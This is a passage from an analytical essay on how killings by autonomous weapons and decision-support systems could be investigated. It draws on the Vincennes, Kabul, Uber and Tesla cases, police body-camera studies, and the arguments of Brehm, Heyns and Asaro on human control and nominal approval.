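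Investigators can often manage without a full explanation of the software's decision. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with robot swarms in emergencies, argues that people need enough information to explain and challenge a decision, but not every internal computation. A court could learn a lot from a record showing that the software was only 60% confident and that a named official had allowed it to fire at 55% confidence. Engineers need more information to find the cause of the mistake, and if they cannot find it, the safest course is to withdraw the gun.

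### A minimum specification

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends that drones and other robots keep tamper-evident logs of what they perceive, decide and do. It notes that car makers already face comparable rules for vehicle software, and expects the first requirement to cover other fields only after an incident forces it. For an autonomous weapon used by police or border guards, a reasonable minimum would be:

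1. The recorder captures all seven kinds of record in the table, with uncompressed sensor data from five minutes before each shot to five minutes after it.
2. The weapon can add to the log but cannot change or erase it.
3. The weapon cannot fire unless the recorder and every sensor channel are working.
4. An independent body receives a hash code at least once a minute and immediately after each shot.
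5. The owner keeps an exact copy of the software and a matching processor until any investigation and court case have ended.
6. Independent investigators can obtain the log, the software and technical help without the permission of the force that used the weapon.
7. Before deployment, outside testers stage a shooting and try to reconstruct it from the records.

The staged shooting would apply the method of the exoskeleton experiment to a weapon, and might reveal a missing channel before anyone died. Testers could score the result with the measure in *SecODD*, the share of required evidence that is available when an incident occurs.

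The equipment would cost little compared with a weapon. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system took about 48 millionths of a second to log a typical entry, and the tamper protection added 36 bytes to the entry. They estimate that publishing the codes for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network. At ten decisions a second, publishing the codes for a six-hour night would cost about $5.

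The people needed for audits would cost more. Crosby and Wallach's design in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* relies on outside auditors who repeatedly challenge the owner of a log to prove that it is intact. Those auditors must be paid, and investigators who can read a weapon's log will often need technical training and security clearance. Each software update would also add another version to archive and test. The evidence must make sense to judges and families as well. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) stresses that such evidence only makes legal accountability possible, and that political and legal institutions must then act on it.

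The rule that the gun cannot fire without a working recorder creates a safety risk. An attacker might disable the gun by damaging the recorder, or a faulty drive might leave a guard post undefended. The guards would then have to defend themselves, as they would if the gun jammed, so the state could not rely on the gun alone. A police force that adopted the specification could not use an exploding drone that keeps radio silence, because such a drone could not meet it.

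## Whether machine records beat human testimony

Some roboticists think machines would provide more reliable evidence about killings than the soldiers and police officers they replace. If they are right, the duty to investigate killings could be a reason for states to adopt autonomous weapons rather than insist on human shooters.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of this view. He wrote that autonomous systems working alongside soldiers could be capable of "independently and objectively monitoring ethical behavior in the battlefield by all parties", and could report any violations they observed. Their presence alone might lead soldiers to commit fewer violations. *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* extends the claim to human rights violations. It adds that robots will probably have better battlefield sensors than people, that they can combine information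 from more sources, and that engineers can build them without emotions that cloud judgment.

Arkin's claim is strongest as a comparison, because it requires only that machine records be better than the evidence investigators usually get, not that they be perfect. A police officer who has just shot someone saw part of the scene, for a few seconds, while afraid. The officer may remember it wrongly or lie to avoid prison, and colleagues may support the lie. A camera records exact times, and its images are the same whoever asks for them. In Diyarbakır, the authorities could not say which officer had killed Tarık Ataykaya, but an autonomous launcher could have logged every shot.

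Arkin's original claim is about a machine that monitors people, which an unarmed drone could do. An autonomous weapon would instead have to record its own attacks, and it would belong to the state under investigation.

A machine record also helps an investigation only if somebody preserves it, an independent body can obtain it, and somebody interprets it correctly. Arkin's argument is mostly about recording, but in several well-known inquiries the machines recorded a great deal and most of the problems arose afterwards.

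### An airliner that the crew thought was diving

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the testimony of the ship's crew with the data their equipment had recorded. The sailor who coordinated tactical information repeatedly announced that the approaching aircraft was descending and gaining speed. Three others on watch supported him, although it is unclear whether they reached that view independently. The tapes showed that the airliner climbed continuously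 from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It was inside its air corridor and was transmitting the code the airport had assigned.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, had also logged the buttons operators pressed and the information available on their consoles. Investigators could therefore tell that the sailor's screen would have shown the aircraft climbing while he reported that it was diving. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the same information on his console but did not check it. Without the tapes, investigators would have had little evidence from the ship to contradict the four sailors who agreed that the aircraft was descending.

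According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American military officer, had already told the public, wrongly, in his first account that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour.

The Vincennes is the best evidence for Arkin's claim, but the tapes could not show why the crew made its mistake. The crew's memories differed so much from the data that the lead investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. The medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way reject information that does not fit. The crew had also once received a military identification signal, which they linked to an Iranian F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft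 on the ground at Bandar Abbas, but investigators could not confirm this.

Senior officers who read the same evidence disagreed about how much the false reports had mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had settled the issue. The captain testified that it was one piece of information among many. An investigator applying the honest-belief test would need to know how much weight he gave it, which no recording could show.

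The Navy preserved the evidence well. Immediately after the attack, it had the tapes delivered by hand to a naval laboratory, with a record of who had held them. But the force under investigation therefore also held and analysed the data. Fogarty was a senior officer of Central Command, which was responsible for the operation. His inquiry would therefore probably not have met the European Court's standard of independence, but it still discredited the crew's account.

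The UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), also ordered a separate fact-finding investigation and later recorded that all parties had cooperated fully (*Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization*, 1992).

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no one in the Navy faced disciplinary action. The Pentagon did promise to modify the Aegis displays, whose large screens in front of the captain could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider adding an indicator of whether a contact was ascending or descending. The tapes supported this change because they showed that the radar had worked but the correct altitude had not reached the captain.

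### Eight hours of video in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. American forces had watched the car for about eight hours and had long video footage of it.

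General Frank McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, described the errors at a press briefing, which the command published as *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). Intelligence reports had repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla, and Ahmadi's car had stopped at a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. The strike team watched men load the boot with what it judged to be explosives. The team reported a second explosion after the strike, but a propane tank behind the car most likely caused it.

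The team also misjudged who was at the target, reporting two adult men. When reports of civilian deaths arrived, they reviewed the footage and found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. CBS News reported that a child had been visible two minutes before the launch, but nobody had noticed. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* describes the scenes as murky.

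Arkin's argument about emotions only partly applies to this failure. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, led a second inquiry and accepted that the troops were under stress, but he also blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. A program that looked for white Corollas near a suspect compound could make the same mistake without any stress, although it might also have spotted the child. Said recommended adding someone to the strike team whose job was to challenge its conclusions, according to Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021).

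The preserved footage let the military correct itself, because analysts could watch it again with a different question in mind, which they could not have done with a memory. But reports of civilian casualties prompted the review, and McKenzie acknowledged that his investigators had also used material from The New York Times. The United States had nobody on the ground near the target. The video could show Ahmadi's car stopping at an office and men unloading jugs, but not that he was doing ordinary work, which his colleagues could explain.

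The footage did not make the authorities candid either. On the day of the strike, Central Command said it was assessing possible civilian casualties but had no indications of any. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that there were indications inside the command. Six of nine witnesses said they had learned almost immediately that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, still called the strike "righteous". McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times had identified Ahmadi.

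Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. The investigator, Said, interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who were directly involved. He concluded that those involved had genuinely believed the car was a threat and that nobody had broken the law. But the Pentagon classified his full report and published only a one-page summary, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). Obtaining 66 redacted pages of Central Command's earlier inquiry required a lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone strike* (2023).

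There were other cases like Kabul. The New York Times obtained the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014. In one case, American forces struck an Islamic State position in Ramadi, Iraq, after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into the building, and a military review found that the object was a child.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

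A self-driving car is a closer comparison to an autonomous weapon, because software classifies what the car detects and controls how it reacts. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driving seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

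The NTSB established from the car's data that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not properly predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing. No human witness could have given investigators this explanation, and they would want the same kind of explanation after an autonomous gun killed someone.

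The records also helped investigators test the operator's account. Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been monitoring the car's interface and had not used her phones before the crash. A camera inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and records from a streaming service indicated that one of her phones had been playing a television programme. The NTSB concluded that she had been distracted by the phone and that this was the probable cause of the crash.

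Another camera, which faced forward from the car, made the road look misleadingly dark, and Tempe's police chief soon told a newspaper that the collision would have been difficult to avoid. After a fuller investigation, her department concluded that it was entirely avoidable.

The NTSB also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its operators badly. Investigators could not have learned this from the classification log, so they needed company documents and interviews. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

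Conditions for the investigation were unusually good. Uber's engineers needed detailed data to improve a prototype, the company took part in the inquiry, and an experienced independent agency led it. A police force using a finished weapon might store less data and have more reason to withhold it.

### When the owner keeps the data

A later crash shows how the owner's control of the records can delay an investigation. In April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

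The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash. More than five years after the crash, a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's own computer. The files showed the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla then found its copy and said it had made mistakes but had not deliberately hidden anything. That month a federal jury in Miami held the company one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

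The machine had recorded the crash and two copies of the record had survived, so the investigators' problem was getting access to them. Benavides's family had lawyers, a court that could order disclosure and an expert who could read the chip. The family of someone killed by a classified weapon might have none of these.

Governments can hide machine records for years. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after it strayed into Soviet airspace. The South China Morning Post's *KAL 007 real story* describes almost a decade of Soviet cover-up. In December 1992 the International Civil Aviation Organization was still asking for the original tapes from the airliner's cockpit voice and flight data recorders to complete the investigation it had begun nine years earlier.

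The investigators never met the fighter pilot, according to ICAO (1993), but they obtained five newspaper articles from January 1991 in which he answered the questions they had planned to ask. His account had been public for almost two years when ICAO renewed its request for the tapes. Arkin's comparison leaves out this advantage of human witnesses, that a soldier may eventually talk to a journalist even if the army withholds its recordings.

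### What police body cameras have changed

Police body cameras are the largest test of whether recording force makes the people who use it more accountable. They also offer evidence on Arkin's hope that people will behave better when a machine monitors them.

The evidence for that hope is weak. In *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2019), Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock followed 2,224 police officers in Washington, DC, about half of whom were randomly assigned cameras. The cameras had no statistically significant effect on how often officers used force or how many complaints they received. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, which may have hidden part of any effect. Lum and colleagues' 2020 review of 30 studies also found no consistent effect on the use of force, but suggested that cameras might work better where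 officers have less freedom to switch them off.

Many police officers have not switched on their body cameras. In an early trial in Phoenix, Arizona, officers recorded between 13% and 42% of the incidents they were supposed to record, depending on the month. During a 2014 trial in Denver, cameras captured only about a quarter of the incidents in which police used force, according to the city's independent monitor. One reason was that some of the officers involved, such as supervisors, had not received cameras. An autonomous weapon would have an advantage, because engineers could make it record automatically and stop it from firing if the recorder failed.

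Recording a killing does not settle who can see the footage. The news organisation ProPublica examined 79 killings by American police in June 2022 that body cameras had captured. Eighteen months later, the authorities had released footage from only 33 of them. A prosecutor or oversight board may have seen the rest, so this figure measures public release rather than independent access. But the police usually hold the footage, and outside investigators often have to ask them for it.

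When investigators do get footage, they can reach firmer conclusions. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against the city's police, reported in 2020 that it could decide about 76% of fully investigated cases on their merits when it had body-camera footage. Without any video, the figure was 39%, though the two groups of complaints may have differed in other ways. In Chicago, Çubukçu and colleagues (2021) compared police districts as they adopted cameras at different times. Once a district had cameras, investigators dismissed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and upheld more, which can lead to discipline for the officers involved.

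Even clear footage can bias the people who watch it. In a series of experiments, Turner and colleagues (2019) found that viewers judged an officer's actions to be less intentional in body-camera footage than in dashboard-camera footage of the same incident. A body camera barely shows the person wearing it. A gun's camera would likewise show the victim but hardly ever the gun, so investigators should look for footage from another angle.

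### Which questions machines answer better

Machine records are usually better evidence than testimony of what physically happened within range of the sensors. People are bad at judging speeds, distances and times under stress, and an aircraft's recorded altitude is more reliable than the accounts of four frightened sailors. But sensors miss whatever is behind a wall, and they cannot identify a stranger's purpose, which was the central fact about Ahmadi. Neighbours, relatives and colleagues are better sources on a person's purpose.

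Machine records and human testimony are harder to compare as evidence of why force was used. Software can log a classification as it makes it, which could give investigators a record that no human shooter can provide, since a person can only describe a belief later and may lie. But the log must also contain enough explanation to be useful. The Uber record did, because engineers understood how a change of classification affected the car's predictions. Investigators would learn much less from a log that contained only the label "armed person" than from an honest officer.

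Human testimony is better than machine records for finding out who was responsible. A log may identify the person who chose a setting, but investigators must ask why that person chose it, who approved it and what warnings the person had received. Records alone are also not enough to determine whether a killing was lawful, because investigators must still judge how serious the threat was and what else the police could have done.

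Machine records have the greatest advantage over human testimony when the only witnesses have a strong reason to lie, as guards might after a shooting at a remote border post. Even then, the recording must be automatic, protected from tampering and available to independent investigators without the owner's consent. If the owner can withhold it, a human witness who is willing to speak may be more useful than a perfect log.

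Machines can record a weapon's use in detail even when the weapon does not choose its own targets. People decided to fire from the Vincennes and to launch the missile in Kabul, and machines recorded both events in detail. A state can put the same kind of recorder on a gun that an officer aims and fires. Investigators could then check the officer's account against the recording and ask the officer about whatever it did not capture. If software replaced the officer, investigators would have a record of how the software classified the target, but they could no longer question the officer as a witness.

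## Requiring a human to take each lethal decision

A state could instead try to make killings investigable by requiring a person to make each decision to use lethal force. Under this arrangement, called per-decision human control, software may find a target and recommend an attack, but the weapon does not fire until someone decides to shoot that particular person. Investigators can then question whoever made the decision, but this helps only if that person knew enough to answer and is willing to.

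Maya Brehm, Christof Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro have argued that people must decide when to kill. Most of their reasons are unrelated to investigating deaths, so their work supports the argument from investigation less than it seems to.

### What investigators gain from a human decision

A person can answer questions that nobody anticipated, while a log contains only what its designers chose to record. If an operator had shot the farmer with the pipe, investigators could ask whether the man had seemed lost, whether anyone had mentioned the broken water line, or whether a supervisor had complained about slow reactions.

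A human decision may also make a killing easier to investigate, because it gives investigators a belief to which they can apply the test from *Armani Da Silva*. But force can be lawful if the shooter made an honest mistake, so requiring a human decision may also make the killing harder to condemn, which would help the state more than the victim's family.

The authorities can also discipline or prosecute a person. Common Dreams (2014) quotes Heyns as saying that when police officers are less personally involved in using force, it becomes unclear "who is responsible if things go wrong". Heyns was talking about police drones and other remote-controlled weapons, so his concern applies even to weapons that don't choose their own targets. But a court can convict an operator without anyone learning why the software recommended the shot.

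### Brehm's two requirements

Brehm concluded in 2017 that, outside the fighting in a war, people must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged in every instance of force application". They must also, in Brehm's view, stay involved enough in any algorithmic targeting to explain the reasoning behind it in each case. Brehm derives the first requirement from the duty not to kill arbitrarily, and only the second from the duty to investigate.

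The argument for the first requirement starts with the killings at the East German border. In *Streletz*, the European Court of Human Rights objected to both the mines and the "categorical" orders given to the guards. In a related case before the UN Human Rights Committee, Germany said those orders had left the guards no room to consider proportionality. On Brehm's reading, East Germany erred by deciding in advance that its forces would use lethal force against a whole category of people.

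A more accurate weapon would not correct this error. Even if a gun could perfectly distinguish an escaping violent convict from a child who had wandered up to the prison fence, the convict would still have a right to life. The state may kill him only if he poses an imminent threat at that moment.

Brehm finds the same principle in the cases from the Cyprus buffer zone. In *Kallis and Androulla Panayi v. Turkey* (2009), a Cypriot guard had crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart. The authorities still had to assess whether they needed to use lethal force against him, even though he was in uniform. In *Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005), the Court expected state agents to keep "the ability to assess all parameters" and to organise their actions so as to minimise the risk to life.

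Brehm argues that because circumstances keep changing, a process fixed in advance cannot take proper account of the individual it may kill. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti similarly object that an autonomous weapon "pre-binds" the decision. Brehm concludes that a person must be involved each time, even if the weapon fires something less lethal than bullets. The rule also covers guarding prisoners during a war. According to a leading commentary on the Geneva Conventions, guards may not open fire automatically even when a prisoner crosses an established "death line".

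The argument is weakest where it moves from "the state must assess each case" to "a person must assess each case". The Cyprus rulings were about human soldiers, so the judges had no reason to consider whether software could make the assessment. Brehm answers that the law places its obligations on people, and that a machine calculates but does not make legal judgements. Someone who believes that software could weigh an individual threat as it develops might not accept this. In any case, the requirement is unconnected to investigation and would apply even if the gun kept a perfect record.

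For the second requirement, Brehm begins with European data protection law. A 2016 EU directive on police data, by default, bars the authorities from subjecting anyone to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. If a law allows such a decision, the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention, including an explanation. But the directive does not apply to national security.

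Brehm argues that the duty to investigate requires an investigation able to determine whether force was justified, so people must be able to give a "concise, intelligible account" of how the software got from its inputs to its classification. It would "seem to follow", Brehm writes, that a state violates the right to life if it uses a technology that prevents an investigation from the outset from reaching an answer. Brehm also cites *Khodorkovskiy and Lebedev v. Russia* (2013), in which the European Court found a violation because the authorities had not explained how they distributed convicts among prisons, including the method or algorithm they used. That case supports a duty to explain, although it did not involve a death.

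This is the clearest statement of the argument from investigation in the three scholars' work, but it does not require a human to take each decision. An engineer who had no part in the shot could explain the software's classification to investigators. Anyone who cites Brehm as saying that the duty to investigate requires a human to take each lethal decision is merging two separate arguments.

### Heyns on accountability and deliberation

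In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns treated responsibility and human decision-making as separate problems. He warned that programmers, manufacturers and commanders might all be unsuitable to hold responsible, and said that a weapon that made responsibility impossible should be unlawful. But he also suggested that states could assign responsibility before using the weapon, fit it with recording devices and review all the footage after every killing, whoever the victim was.

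Heyns then asked whether it was inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill. He called this an overriding consideration, because if it was, no level of technical competence could justify using them. In 2013 he thought recorders might help with accountability, but he did not offer them as a substitute for a human decision.

Four years later, Heyns connected the two problems more closely in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. He argued that the accountability required by the right to life depends on control, so he found it hard to see how anyone could be responsible without meaningful human control. He also worried that armies would respond to wrongful deaths by improving the technology instead of holding anyone to account.

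The point about accountability is relevant to investigations because investigators have to identify those responsible, but it does not show that investigations require a human to take each lethal decision. Heyns accepted that people who exercise control "at the outer edges" of the process can be held to account, which could include a commander who sets limits on a weapon and then switches it on.

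His other reasons concern the person who may die. Someone must consider whether force is necessary in the particular case, whereas a programmer decides in advance about hypothetical people. Heyns compared the programmer's decision to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. A human may also spare someone they could lawfully kill. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety instead of shooting it down. Such restraint can save lives, but it does not help anyone investigate a death.

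The comparison with the death penalty is relevant to investigation, though Heyns did not make that connection. Brehm notes that the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights objected to mandatory death sentences partly because a higher court could not effectively review them. If the law gave the judge no choice, the appeal court has no reasoning to examine. Investigators face much the same problem when an operator has orders to fire whenever the screen shows "armed".

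For war, Heyns wanted deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but "not necessarily as far as every individual release of force is concerned". The African Commission's rule for policing is stricter on this point.

### Asaro on a duty that nobody can delegate

Asaro argues that people hold the authority to start using lethal force and cannot delegate it to an automated process. A general can delegate authority to a captain because the captain is also a responsible person who can think about the decision, but the general must still supervise. A machine is not responsible for anything. If a commander delegates the decision to one, nobody fulfils the duty to consider whether the person targeted should die. On this view, a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. Asaro would let such a machine advise the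 soldier.

Heyns adopts this argument and puts it more simply, saying that people have no authority to use force without applying their minds and so cannot delegate such authority. Critics such as the American lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman reply that the objection rests on a moral principle that one either accepts or rejects. Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law, under which people are expected to interpret the rules and hear challenges to them.

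That answer is the closest Asaro comes to discussing investigation. A person who has thought about a decision can later defend it to a court, and a relative of the person killed can dispute the reasons. But the duty Asaro describes applies before the killing and does not depend on anyone reviewing the decision afterwards. A soldier who deliberated carefully, fired and died in the same battle would have fulfilled the duty, even though investigators could never question them.

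### When the human witness fails

Human shooters can be poor witnesses, as the crew of the Vincennes were. Officers at the same shooting may also agree on a story before anyone questions them. In *Ramsahai v. the Netherlands* (2007), two Amsterdam policemen stayed in contact after one shot a man dead, and investigators did not question them for nearly three days. The European Court had no evidence that they had colluded, but it held that failing to reduce the risk of collusion was a significant shortcoming.

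A shooter may also say nothing. Nobody could compel the driver who killed Dermot McShane to testify at the inquest, and in many countries suspects may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them. So investigators may learn least from the shooter when they have most reason to suspect a crime. Even a full confession may not lead to punishment, since, as Heyns points out, soldiers are judged mostly by fellow soldiers, who tend to sympathise with them.

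States have also failed to investigate killings in which people took every decision. *Isayeva v. Russia* concerned Russian aircraft that bombed a Chechen village in February 2000. The European Court found that investigators had made "surprisingly few attempts to find an explanation" for serious and credible allegations. They had pilots and commanders to question, so the weapon did not cause their failure.

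The Sentry Tech guns on the Gaza border are closer to the example of the farmer. According to Brehm, no sentry gun in use in 2017 attacked without direct human intervention, and control centres reportedly filmed the area around the Israeli guns constantly. Yet the Israeli army refused to say how many Palestinians the system had killed. After one incident in 2010, it was unclear whether the casualties were farmers or gunmen. The public learned little from either the human operator or the recording.

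A human decision is therefore not enough to make a killing investigable, and it is not always necessary. Mines kill without a human deciding on each death, yet East German leaders were convicted over a border regime that included them. The leaders argued that they could not have foreseen their prosecution, but the European Court of Human Rights replied that they could not rely on laws they had made themselves.

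A human decision-maker helps an investigation most when the other evidence is ambiguous. If the video of the farmer is too dark to show where he was pointing the pipe, an operator who heard him shouting to the guards could supply the missing fact. But if the operator saw only the same dark video, they could explain the decision to fire but not what the farmer was doing.

Heyns admits that states often fail to achieve accountability in practice, but he thinks it must at least be possible in principle, because otherwise the rule against arbitrary killing loses its force. This is a good reason to reject a weapon that rules out accountability, but a weaker reason to reject an auditable one, since investigators could trace a death to the people who chose the weapon's settings and deployed it.

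### What useful control must include

Simply adding a person to the process may achieve nothing. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats, starts from the premise that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. Asaro similarly regards a human decision as necessary but not sufficient, and thinks a badly informed or rushed operator may be no better than an automaton. Such an operator would also be almost no help to an investigator.

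The operator needs enough information to judge whether the machine is wrong. The screen should show the image, the confidence score and any conflicting signs, and the operator should have another source to check, such as a radio link to the guards. Brehm mentions *Gahramanov v. Azerbaijan* (2013), in which border control held an airline passenger because of a database error until an official intervened and corrected it. If the official had seen only the faulty entry, the mistake would have been much harder to find.

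The operator also needs time to deliberate. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, published by ICRAC, an international group of scholars that Asaro helped to found, distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slower deliberation. Deliberation takes attention and memory, and stress easily disrupts it. An operator who has three seconds to respond may react without deliberating and later sincerely offer a reason that played no part in the decision.

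But the police may use lethal force only against an immediate threat, so an operator will often have only seconds to decide. The solution is to involve the operator earlier. Someone who has watched the farmer for ten minutes can make a much better decision in three seconds than someone who has just been called to the screen by an alarm. This is a practical reason for Brehm's demand that people be engaged *continuously*.

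Operators must be able to reject a recommendation without disobeying an order or harming their careers, and the weapon should fire only if they actively approve the shot. If it fires whenever nobody objects in time, investigators cannot tell whether the operator agreed with the recommendation or was not paying attention.

The operator should also record a reason before firing. A few spoken words are enough, such as "man aiming rifle at the guard post". Investigators could compare them with the video, and the operator could not change them after learning that the man was holding a pipe. In an emergency, the operator could speak while taking aim. Operators who approve targets routinely may start repeating a stock phrase, but investigators could treat the repetition as a sign that nobody was really deciding.

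Human control over each lethal decision helps an investigator only if a log records what the operator saw, how long the decision took and what reason the operator gave. A state that puts a person in charge of the system therefore still has to make the system auditable.

### Approving each shot or a whole mission

A commander could instead approve a bounded mission, in which a weapon may attack a certain kind of target within a limited area and time. Brehm sees some scope for this in war. If a weapon can reach only a small area, operates briefly and attacks only objects with the shape and heat signature of enemy tanks, its users can arguably presume that whatever it attacks is a lawful target. The presumption becomes harder to defend as the area, time or target description broadens, especially if the weapon may attack anything shaped like a human.

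Even then, Brehm wants people to supervise each attack continuously, or at least to check on it often. The legal scholar Peter Margulies proposes a similar approach called "dynamic diligence". People would limit where and how long the weapon operates on its own, review its performance frequently and adjust it when necessary, but they would not approve every target in advance.

Suppose instead that a commander had approved only the mission, authorising the sentry gun to shoot armed people on a strip of border between dusk and dawn. The commander could explain why the strip needed guarding and why nobody expected farmers there at night, and investigators could test those beliefs against patrol reports. But the commander would know nothing about the farmer or why the gun classified him as armed.

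The difference shrinks as the mission narrows. In Heyns's example of a hostage-taker exposed for a split second, the police could choose the man and let the software choose only the moment to fire. The officer in charge could then explain almost everything that matters about the death, including why the police had given up on negotiation. The number of approvals matters less to an investigator than whether the reasons for an approval were also reasons for killing the particular person who died.

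Outside war, a broad mission can be unlawful even if the deaths it causes can be investigated. If the commander kept full records and the gun worked as intended, investigators might easily establish why the farmer died. They would also find that nobody had considered whether he was threatening anyone when the gun fired.

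## Routine human approval of targets chosen by a machine

Even if a state has a person approve every shot, that person may never consider whether the target is dangerous. If the sentry gun's operator presses "approve" on every alert, a human officially decided to kill the farmer, but the operator can tell investigators only what they could already read in the gun's log.

Signing off like this, without really checking the machine's recommendation, is nominal approval. This is a particular risk with decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. These systems are not autonomous weapons, because a person must give the order to fire, so a rule that requires only a human decision permits them. Armies already use them on a large scale, so most of the evidence comes from war, where reviewers mainly ask whether a target is military rather than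 whether a person poses an immediate threat.

### What an approval tells an investigator

At a minimum, an approval identifies a reviewer who could have stopped the attack. Investigators also need to know whether the reviewer had any independent information and used it. They can look at how long the reviewer had the file open, which images the reviewer viewed, and how many other targets the reviewer approved or refused during the same shift. They should also find out what checks the reviewer's orders required.

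These facts can contradict a reviewer's later account. If the operator claims to have approved the target because the farmer seemed to be aiming at the guards, but never opened the video, the claim cannot be true. A four-second approval in a run of 200 with no refusals is good evidence of how the unit worked, though it reveals almost nothing about the man who died.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli army system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 for two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Common Dreams, Abraham spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets during the war. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, puts the number of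 potential targets at 37,000.

In an extract published by Longreads (2024), Abraham wrote that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the system had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was male. The officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, a figure that +972 said came from the army's own check of a random sample of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked.

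Checking a target's sex could catch some errors, because the officers assumed that the armed groups had no women fighters. But a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass this check. If investigators later asked why the army had killed him, the reviewer could say only that he was a man and his name was on the list.

The army rejected this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Conversation quotes the army's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It also cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye the year before that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

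Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the two accounts are partly compatible, since both have software gathering information and a person reviewing the result. They differ on how much analysis takes place in between. Both could be true, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Records of how long reviewers spent on each file, and what they opened, would do much to settle the matter, but the army does not appear to have published any.

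Later scholarship has not settled the question either. Shany and Shereshevsky think that decision-support systems may have contributed to the very high number of civilian deaths in Gaza, but that anger, loose interpretations of the law and the presence of militants among civilians may have contributed too. The 20-second figure is still one anonymous officer's description of their own work, though it is plausible, partly because such a short review saves so much labour. One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

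### How much a sign-off adds

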